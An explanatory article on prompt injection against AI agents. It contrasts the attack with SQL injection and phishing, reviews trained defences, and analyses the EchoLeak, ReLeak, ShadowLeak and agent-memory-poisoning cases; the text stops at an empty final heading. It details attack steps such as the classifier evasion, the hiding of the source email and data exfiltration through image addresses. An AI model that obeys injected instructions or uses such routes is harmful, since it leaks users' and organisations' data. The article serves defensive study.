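# Prompt injection compared with other security threats to AI agents

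## What prompt injection is and how software flaws are recorded

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model (LLM), a model that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as an instruction, against the intent of the developer or user. The attack does not depend on an error in the program's code. It became a serious security concern as companies connected LLMs to mailboxes, browsers and command lines, because an injected instruction could then make the system take actions as well as produce text.

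Security teams have a decades-old routine for handling errors in program code, which uses public identifiers, a catalogue of error types, severity scores and patches. The routine only partly fits prompt injection.

### How instructions and content end up in one prompt

An LLM-integrated application is a program that builds prompts from its own instructions and other text, sends them to an LLM and uses the replies. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe the basic pattern in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*. The developer writes a fixed prompt with a gap for the user's input, and the model receives the combined text. For example, the prompt for a translation service needs little more than a one-sentence instruction followed by the user's text.

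An email assistant works the same way with more parts. Suppose a user asks it to find the latest email with a travel itinerary, pull out the flight number and forward it to a partner. (This example is from a 2024 post in software developer Simon Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025).) The application starts with the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, which describe the assistant's job and the tools it may call, such as searching and sending mail. It then adds the user's request. The model produces a search command. Ordinary program code runs the search and adds the text of the matching emails at the end. The model then processes the whole sequence and produces a command to send the message.

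The sequence now contains text from the developer, the user and whoever wrote the emails. If an email sender has asked for the latest sales figures to be sent to an outside address, that request appears in the same sequence as the user's, also in plain English, and the model may act on it.

A program like this is an agent, an LLM-integrated application in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, add that an agent observes the results of its actions and adapts the next ones. This loop keeps bringing in outside text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, sort an agent's inputs by how far it can trust them. The system prompt and the user's request generally count as trusted, the results of tool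 calls count as untrusted, and document databases and training data fall in between. An agent holds all of these inputs in a single context, whereas a conventional program can give each kind its own channel.

Developers label the parts of a current model's input with role tags, which mark where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's output begins and ends. Each role is supposed to carry a certain authority. For example, when a web page arrives as tool output, the model should use it as information and never follow instructions in it. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on a passage's style than on its tag, so the model tends to give text written like a user's request the authority of a user.

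### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A user of a writing tool, for example, types text that overrides the developer's instructions. This mainly harms the tool's provider, whose hidden prompt leaks or who ends up paying for the attacker's own use of the model.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no direct access to the application and plants the text in content that the application will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses an LLM to score each CV against the requirements of a job. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is the victim, as is the owner of a mailbox when a hostile email redirects an assistant, and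 neither of them typed anything unusual. In both direct and indirect prompt injection, the attacker subverts the application and the instructions it runs on.

A jailbreak is an attempt by a user to make a model produce what its safety training forbids. It does not require text from anyone else. Under Willison's test, an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text. A jailbreak can harm the model's maker, usually through embarrassment, or third parties, if the answer helps someone commit a crime. Willison wrote in March 2024 that he did not think he had heard of a real case of a jailbreak leading to such a crime.

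Jailbreaks have had more serious consequences since then. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had shown the government's report, said that the testers had given Fable 5 insecure code. It refused to review the code for security issues, then complied when they asked it to fix the code. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, according to the statements collected in Willison's *16 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (2026). Whether or not it was a jailbreak, it was not prompt injection, because the testers were acting as users and nobody had slipped text into another person's assistant.

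The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters when buying protection. A filter trained on jailbreaks learns to detect attempts to obtain forbidden material, so it may miss an email that asks an assistant to forward sales figures. The two attacks do overlap, because many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them.

Several security catalogues, however, count jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. In January 2024 the US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that placed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. In an entry in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, Willison called this a misclassification. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, by the security vendor Pillar Security, notes that two widely used references do the same as NIST: the 2025 list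 of LLM risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. If such a catalogue ranks prompt injection highly, jailbreaks may be part of the reason.

### From a private report to a named attack

The AI safety startup Preamble made the first known report of prompt injection privately, as security researchers normally do. On 3 May 2022 it wrote to OpenAI that text supplied for a classification task could take over GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an account by another security firm, credits the report to Preamble's Jon Cefalu.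 Little happened in public for the next four months. GPT-3 had no quick fix, as Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* later explained, so the problem was still there when other people found it.

On 11 September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of input text that overrode GPT-3's instructions. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which user input becomes part of a database command. Willison also showed that the same method could make a model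 reveal the developer's prompt.

Within days, on 15 September, Twitter users began using the attack to make a GPT-3 bot repeat whatever they liked. Remoteli.io, a remote jobs site, ran the bot to reply to tweets about remote work. Hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI.

All of these were direct injections. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named the indirect kind in February 2023. It pointed out that an application that retrieves web pages or reads email will take in prompts from people who never use it. An attacker could place a prompt on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, send it by email, or trick a user into copying it from a website into a chatbot. The paper demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion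 tools and test applications built on GPT-4. In Bing's browser sidebar, text on a page that was invisible to the human reader still affected the model. The paper also described an email assistant that reads a hostile message and forwards it to other people, which would make the prompt a kind of worm. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but they were qualitative and did not measure how often it succeeds.

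In an early test of direct injection, Liu and colleagues tried the known techniques on ten commercial applications and had only partial success on two. Attacks failed because some applications treated the user's input as material to analyse, others imposed strict formats, and others took so many steps that a request timed out. The team then built an automated attack called HouYi, which infers what an application does from the application's replies. It then composes an input in three parts: text that looks like normal use, a separator that leads the model to treat the earlier context as finished, and the attacker's own request. HouYi adjusts these parts after each failure.

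HouYi worked on 31 of 36 applications, or 86 per cent, and ten vendors confirmed the findings, including the maker of the note-taking service Notion. The team tested five goals, including extracting the hidden prompt, getting free use of the model and generating spam, with five tries at each. An application counted as vulnerable if any try succeeded, so the 86 per cent is not the success rate of a single attempt. In 27 of the 31 vulnerable applications, all five tries succeeded at each of the four goals other than extracting the hidden prompt. The team extracted what looked like the developer's prompt from only 13. Of the five applications where the attack failed, three ran on specialised models and a fourth put the model's output through several rounds of processing. The study shows how easily people could misuse the LLM products of 2023 at the provider's expense, but it did not test whether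 an outsider could steal from their users.

### How an ordinary flaw gets a number, a type and a score

A software flaw here means an error in program code or configuration that an attacker can exploit and that a change to the code or configuration can remove. For example, a hypothetical mail program automatically saves every attachment under the file name the sender chose. Its programmers forgot to check whether that name would place the file outside the attachments folder.

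The *weakness* is the type of mistake, failing to confine a file path to its folder, which programmers have made in thousands of products. The *vulnerability* is that mistake in version 4.2 of this mail program. An *exploit* is a working way to use the vulnerability, such as a message whose attachment is saved to the folder from which the computer launches programs at login. The *threat* is the possibility that someone, such as a gang that steals from accounting firms, will use it. The *incident* occurs when the gang's message arrives at one of those firms and the planted program runs. Published lists of threats often mix these levels, listing a type of attack alongside a type of mistake.

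If a researcher finds the flaw before the gang does, the researcher reports it privately to the vendor, often with a date on which the details will become public. The vendor or another authorized body gives the flaw a CVE number, which consists of a year and a serial number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a register that the non-profit MITRE launched in 1999. The number only identifies the flaw, so that everyone who writes about it or scans a network for it can be sure they mean the same one.

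The record usually also lists a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. The mail program's mistake is CWE-22, and prompt injection has an entry as CWE-1427.

A third system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, the assessor answers four questions about how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account and whether a user must do something. Three more concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each answer has a fixed value, and for a flaw whose effects stay within the component that contains it, the score is the sum of two parts:

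- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability

The sum is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. The mail program gets the worst answer to every question, so exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. Each of the three losses has the value 0.56, so the impact is about 5.9 and the score is 9.8. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. If the victim had to open the message first, the value for user interaction would drop from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. The formula doesn't include how many people use the program or whether anyone has attacked it, so a CVSS score alone cannot show how large a threat is.

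The vendor then releases version 4.3, which checks the file name. Customers who install it no longer have the vulnerability, and the rest can find the version they need in the record.

Prompt injections can go through the same process. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, cites EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that received the number CVE-2025-32711 and a score of 9.3. Negotiations over publication also resemble those for other software flaws. In summer 2025 the security company Tenable twice reminded OpenAI that it would soon publish an advisory about a prompt injection carried in a ChatGPT web address. Three days before the deadline, OpenAI replied with two changes, one to a link-safety feature and one to stop prompts from submitting themselves (Tenable, *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, 2025). These changes affect how text gets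 into the model and what can get out, but not the model's ability to distinguish instructions from content, so the next route in may need another advisory.

In November 2023, Willison, who had worked close to security for some twenty years, said he was used to someone finding a vulnerability, working out the fix, applying it and telling everyone, but that this was not happening with prompt injection. This raises the question of what makes prompt injection different from a flaw that a patch can remove, and whether that difference is permanent. Another question is how high it ranks among the threats to AI agents, which also run on ordinary code that contains mistakes.

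## Why the cure for SQL injection does not work on prompt injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, for which developers have had a reliable cure for years. In a post of 8 December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that prompt injection may never have such a cure. Many people with web security experience assume that the two attacks are alike, a comparison David C called dangerous because it can undermine the protections that developers choose.

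### A login form and a recruiting tool

SQL is the language in which many programs send commands to databases. Suppose a website checks logins by putting whatever the visitor types into the gaps in this command:

`SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '[name]' AND password = '[password]'`

(A real site would store passwords in scrambled form, but the attack works the same way.) The database receives the finished line and only then works out its structure, using the quotation marks to tell where the name starts and stops. A visitor called O'Brien causes an error by accident because the apostrophe ends the name early, and the database tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker ends the name early on purpose and then adds SQL that cancels the password check, so the site logs the attacker in to somebody else's account.

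A parameterised query changes the order of events. The program first sends the command with two marked gaps and no user input:

`SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?`

The database uses this to determine that it will search the table of users and compare two columns with two values. The program then supplies the values separately. The database treats the attacker's whole text, including the apostrophe, as a name. No user has that name, so the login fails. Rewording the attack doesn't help, because the database never interprets a value as a command.

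Like the unsafe login form, the NCSC's recruiting tool combines the developer's instruction with outside text, in this case a candidate's CV containing a hidden line. As the model writes the score, it computes the probability of each possible next token from the whole sequence so far, including the hidden line.

| | Parameterised login query | Recruiting tool |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes | a command with marked gaps | an instruction with a gap for the CV |
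| Before outside text arrives | the database fixes the command's structure | no step fixes what the model will do |
| When it arrives | the database compares it with stored values | the model computes its output from the instruction and the CV together |
| A hidden command | has no effect | may change the score |

A developer can put the instruction and the CV in separate fields, but the software joins the fields into one sequence before the model processes them. As David C puts it, inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'". The software can also process the instruction in advance and store the result, which saves time when there are a thousand CVs to score, but the stored result doesn't limit what the model can do when a CV arrives.

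A database can check a name without interpreting it, but the recruiting tool is useful only because the CV's meaning affects the score. The recruiter wants the tool to treat the CV as evidence about the candidate and never as a command, a distinction a database doesn't have to make.

### The confused deputy

David C instead proposes an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

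Tymshare's compiler saved statistics about its own use in a system folder, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The folder also held the billing records. Users could have the compiler save debugging notes in a file of their choice, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

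Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the system and the user, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved this, because the folder held other sensitive files and might get more. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

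Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging notes would have to supply one for the output file. A user with no right to change the billing file would not have a capability for that file to give the compiler.

This works because the compiler's programmer knows which lines of code save the statistics and which save the user's notes, and can give each the right authority. An email assistant also has its user's authority while it processes requests from strangers, but the same model computes every action from all the text together. No separate line of code handles a stranger's request. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks rather than expecting to eliminate them.

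Capabilities can still help outside the model. David C endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant would then have no access to the sales figures while reading a stranger's email. In the recruiting tool, the rule could prevent malicious instructions in a CV from exposing other candidates' details. It would not protect the score, because the tool has to base the score on the candidate's own text.

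### What changes for attackers and defenders

SQL injection depends on a programmer's mistake, such as joining strings instead of using a parameterised query. Prompt injection can work on the recruiting tool even if a reviewer finds nothing to correct in its code, and the attacker doesn't need to know how to program.

The attacker can also word the request in an unlimited number of ways, so David C warns against filters that block known phrases. An injection can look like ordinary work email. One that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring, with a list of tasks for the assistant. One task is to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that filters which sort incoming text into safe and malicious don't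 usually catch such developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

Lists of permitted actions have a different weakness. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor quoted in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), says that in some attacks the agent needed only commands that were already on the list.

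A prompt injection may also work only some of the time, whereas an SQL injection that works on a given query will normally work every time. In OpenAI's tests, the restructuring email worked half the time with one particular request from the user. This makes testing less informative, since a model that resists an attack ten times may follow it the eleventh. It also means that attackers can improve their chances by trying repeatedly. If a message had a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 messages would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

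### Training a model to respect a boundary

Several research teams have tried to give models the boundary that David C says they lack. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's message and both outrank tool output. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a training dataset for the same purpose.

StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, is closer to the database solution. It puts instructions and data in separate channels and relies on a model trained to follow only the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that this requires retraining the model and changing its interface, which a company that rents access to someone else's model may be unable to do.

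SecAlign, by some of the same researchers, trains a model on pairs of answers to prompts that contain both a user's request and an injected one. In each pair, one answer carries out the user's request and the other carries out the injected one, and the model is trained to prefer the first.

A model normally converts a given token into the same vector, a long list of numbers, wherever the token came from. ASIDE rotates the vectors of untrusted tokens by 90 degrees, so a word in the CV starts out with a different vector from the same word in the instruction.

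Training can put the boundary between instructions and data in the wrong place. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a SecAlign-trained version of Llama 3.3 on school mathematics problems. With one worked example before the question, its accuracy fell to 2 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the original model. The SecAlign model often answered the example instead of the question. In a test conversation, it ignored a note specifying chocolate chip cookies, wrote a recipe for pad thai, and continued the recipe when the user asked about something else.

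ASIDE did worse with agents. With ASIDE, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B completed 10 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark and almost none in three others, because it could no longer call tools. Shilov and colleagues had to adapt ASIDE to this model themselves, so the method may be able to do better.

Their own method, Heads of Security (HoS), works on attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. A model has many attention heads. Each head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on information in proportion. HoS labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the template, and each head learns a multiplier between 0 and 1, called a gate, for each label. If *a* is a token's original weight and *s* is its gate, then

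new weight = *s* × *a* ÷ (the sum of *s* × *a* over all tokens)

For example, suppose a head divides its attention equally between the recruiter's instruction and the hidden line in the CV. If the gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the hidden line's share falls from 50 per cent to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still use the rest of the CV.

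To test this, the team used reinforcement learning to train attacking models that turned an attacker's goal into an injection suited to a particular target. The team then measured how often the attacking models achieved goals they had not seen in training. The best attacker succeeded 97 per cent of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, even though OpenAI had already trained that model on the instruction hierarchy. The success rate was 85 per cent with SecAlign added and 10 per cent with HoS. On Llama 3.3, it was 99 per cent without either defence, 82 per cent with SecAlign and 1 per cent with HoS.

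The low figures for HoS may partly reflect weak attackers. An attacker that trains against HoS rarely succeeds, so it gets little feedback, and attackers trained against SecAlign did better against HoS than those trained against HoS itself. In a second test, an attack with full access to the model's internals reached a 50 per cent success rate against HoS too, but needed about three times as much computation as against the other versions. On the harder of two benchmarks, that was about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a single data-centre chip can perform in minutes.

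HoS reproduces one half of a parameterised query, because the application assigns the labels and nothing the candidate writes can change them. An experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that this improves on role tags alone. They built classifiers to measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage, and trained them on identical web text inside different tags so that they could learn only the effect of the tags. Changing the tags on passages of a model's own reasoning barely changed the result. The passages registered as reasoning with a probability of 85 per cent in their original tags, 83 per cent without tags and 85 per cent inside user tags. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2 per cent where this measure showed the least confusion about roles and 70 per cent where it showed the most. HoS reduces how strongly injected text registers as a user's.

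The labels provide only half of the cure, because the model's response to them is still learned. A database has no code for executing a value, but in a model with HoS, untrusted text still passes through the same network that carries out instructions, and the gates never close completely.

A theorem from June 2026 deals with this remaining path. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal classifier that tries to tell from a model's internal representation whether a piece of text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is

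½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far the two kinds of representation differ, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best classifier is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude from this, and from the way attention mixes text, that no defence working entirely inside such a model can guarantee perfect security.

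The theorem assumes, without proof, that the two kinds of text overlap in the representations from which a model computes its actions. Its definition of security also requires exactly the same probabilities for any two inputs with the same meaning, so even a tiny difference counts as a failure. The result therefore rules out a guarantee of security but doesn't show how often attacks succeed. It also does not apply to designs that enforce separation, such as those with separate encoders for the two kinds of text or a program outside the model that authorises every action.

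Even a perfect boundary would leave two problems. First, some tasks require an agent to follow outside instructions, such as a software package's installation guide, and HoS cannot identify which outside instructions the user has authorised. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective because existing benchmarks mostly leave out such tasks. Second, false data can do harm without containing any instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that it can end up in the arguments of a tool call, for instance as the account number for a payment the user requested.

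On this evidence, a learned boundary can make injections much rarer, but it doesn't give the assurance that a parameterised query does. David C's claim that prompt injections may never be totally mitigated is about current LLMs, and better designs could change that. Buffer overflows, in which a computer runs an attacker's data as code, also arose from storing instructions and data together. Pant and colleagues estimate that containing them took about thirty years and several layers of protection, including hardware that can mark parts of memory as non-executable.

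### The comparison with phishing

OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access, as phishing emails do. *Understanding prompt injections* calls it "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

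OpenAI's March 2026 post compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker will sometimes believe a false story, so the employer also uses software to limit the amount. Similarly, an attack on an agent needs both a way to influence it and a dangerous action for it to take, and a developer can restrict the action. For example, a mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, and then either ask the user or block the transmission.

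Prompt injection most resembles deceiving a person in cases where separating instructions from data would not help. For example, a candidate who invents a degree gives an AI recruiting tool no instruction. The tool may believe the claim, as a human recruiter might, and the remedy in both cases is to check with the university.

The comparison with a con artist explains less well why injections work. A con artist needs a believable story, but in an experiment by Ye and colleagues an absurd one worked almost as well. They took harmful requests and added fake reasoning written in the style of the model's own. The models complied in 63 per cent of cases when the reasoning was plausible and in 60 per cent when it was absurd. Keeping the same argument but changing its style cut the success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. The models seem to have misjudged where the text came from, so being more sceptical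 of its content might not have helped.

Prompt injection also differs from phishing in scale. Two employees may react differently to the same phishing email, but millions of people use copies of the same model, and an attacker with an account can practise on it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to spot phishing but only the developer can repair a model. This is a fair criticism of some of OpenAI's December advice to users, such as avoiding broad requests and checking confirmations carefully. It applies less to the March post, which makes the work the responsibility of the system's designers.

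### Four attacks from July 2026

In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that the flaw was the same each time. One way to test this is to ask which of the attacks would still work on a model that never followed instructions in untrusted text.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can read a user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document. The security company Manifold found that another extension with access to the claude.ai website could start these tasks by sending the page a fake mouse click. Browsers mark clicks that come from a script, but Anthropic's code did not check the mark. Anthropic had written the prompt that reached the model, and the choice of model made no difference because the bug was in the extension (The Hacker News, 2026).

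Manifold nevertheless classified the attack as indirect prompt injection under OWASP's categories. It gave the flaw a CVSS score of 7.7 in the default mode, where the user still has to approve the task, and 9.6 when the user has turned approval off. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May and said that one line of code would fix it, but there was still no patch on 14 July.

Anthropic had already applied something like a parameterised query to this extension. An earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, had let other extensions send Claude any text. In May Anthropic limited them to choosing one of nine prepared tasks by its identifier, so they could no longer write their own commands. The security company LayerX, which found ClaudeBleed, called it a confused-deputy problem. This one can be fixed because ordinary code can check who is making the request. Restricting input to prepared tasks wouldn't work for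 the recruiting tool, which has to accept whatever candidates write.

The second attack is prompt injection. Personal agents such as OpenClaw keep notes from one session to the next. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single email could make such agents save a false fact or preference. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent stored the falsehood without telling the user and acted on it in a later session. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 40 of 56 on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6.

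The imaginary model would resist that email, but the attack shows how hard it is to keep track of which text is untrusted. HoS, for example, normally labels a model's own output as trusted. If an agent writes a note because of an email and later loads the note as its own memory, the note won't carry the email's untrusted label unless the application has recorded where the note came from.

The attack also weakens David C's recommendation to watch for failed tool calls as a sign that an attacker is refining an attack. Zhang and colleagues refined theirs on their own imitation of an agent, so the victim would receive only the finished email.

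In the third case, the security company Semgrep worked with a poisoned open-weight model, a downloadable model that someone had altered to misbehave. The boundary would not help here, because the attacker has tampered with the model that would have to follow it. Users need to check where the model came from, as with any other supply-chain attack.

The fourth team, at PromptArmor, studied connectors, which link assistants to services such as email. A connector's permissions determine how much an injected instruction can reach, so narrowing them reduces the damage even when the model follows the instruction.

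In all four cases, an agent has access or authority that an outsider can misuse. But the weakness David C describes does not explain the fake click or the poisoned model. A company that blamed the fake click on prompt injection might wait for a better model when it only needed to fix its own code.

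## Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025: a prompt injection that received a vulnerability number

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot recorded as CVE-2025-32711, needed both a model that follows instructions in untrusted text and mistakes in the ordinary code around it. An outsider could send an employee one email, and the next time the employee asked Copilot a related question, Copilot would send company data to the outsider's server without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Security cofounder Adir Gruss told Fortune in June 2025 that the company's researchers found the attack after about three months of reverse engineering Copilot.

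### From the inbox to the attacker's server

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adds relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email them, so text written by an outsider can end up in the prompt.

The attacker first needed Copilot to retrieve the email. Many search systems like this convert each passage into a vector and pick the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, so a short email on one subject comes up for few questions. Aim's researchers therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each repeating the same instructions under a heading on something employees often ask about, such as leave or onboarding. The researchers did not know how Copilot's search worked, but it retrieved the email for questions on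 various topics, according to their report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if for the human recipient, with no mention of AI or Copilot. The email also asked the recipient never to refer to it, citing compliance reasons, so Copilot did not name it as a source.

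The model then followed the email's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context, which could include the chat history and any retrieved files, and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this form of the confused deputy problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent.

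A web address in an answer can leak data only when a computer requests it. Microsoft's code removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed those written in a less common notation. An attacker could use such a link to leak data if the user clicked it. To make the attack work without a click, the researchers had Copilot produce an image, because browsers load images automatically.

The last obstacle was the content security policy of Copilot's web page, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and Teams had a preview service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

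| Step | Kind of problem | What Microsoft could change |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves an outsider's email | Design choice | Leave outside email out unless the user asks for it |
| The classifier passes the email | Limit of a trained filter | Train it on more examples, without a guarantee |
| The model obeys and selects private data | Model behaviour | Train the model to resist, which makes success rarer |
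| An outside address survives in the answer | Software flaw | Recognise every notation, or allow only approved addresses |
| Teams fetches the address | Software flaw | Restrict the preview service or take it off the list |

Microsoft could reliably fix the last two steps in code. It could also have changed the first, but an assistant that ignores outside email is less useful to someone who deals with customers all day. In *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. But in their table of defences, they predict that using only internal sources by default would not stop the final leak, while strict limits on where the browser can connect would. They based these predictions on public material and did not reproduce the attack.

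### What the patch closed

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim disclosed the attack publicly. Microsoft confirmed that the attack had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, but the only known thefts were in the researchers' own tests. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia considered it new because the user did not have to click or point the assistant at a hostile document, and because the attacker could take anything in the assistant's context.

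Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists both scores. The two assessors agreed that the attack was as easy as the scale allows and that the loss of confidentiality was high, which gives 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5 under the formula described earlier. Microsoft added a low loss of integrity, which would bring the score to 8.2. It also judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component, which calls for a different formula and brings the score to 9.3. It is debatable where the component ends in an assistant built to read other systems' data, so assessors who agree on the facts can still disagree about the severity.

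The record also fits a cloud service poorly. It gives no affected version number, and customers had no update to install. According to Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), users had nothing to do and the number was issued for transparency. In November 2026, eighteen months after Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability, the GCVE entry still gave an automated estimate of a 7 per cent chance of exploitation.

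According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. None of the reported changes gave the model a reliable way to distinguish instructions in an email from the user's. In a July post on its defences, Microsoft (2025) called indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of modern LLMs. Like OpenAI, the company therefore tries to limit what a successful injection can do, for example by blocking known ways of extracting data.

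This strategy depends on finding every route by which data can leave. On 3 December 2026 the same laboratory, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). These attacks also began with an email that Copilot retrieved during an ordinary request. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, even though Microsoft had documented a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox. Microsoft closed the routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reported the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made".

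Other companies' assistants have had the same problem. In the ShadowLeak attack, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool look for private data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The researchers reported that the attack worked in all of their repeated tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers and not the user's browser, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network.

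### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability at all

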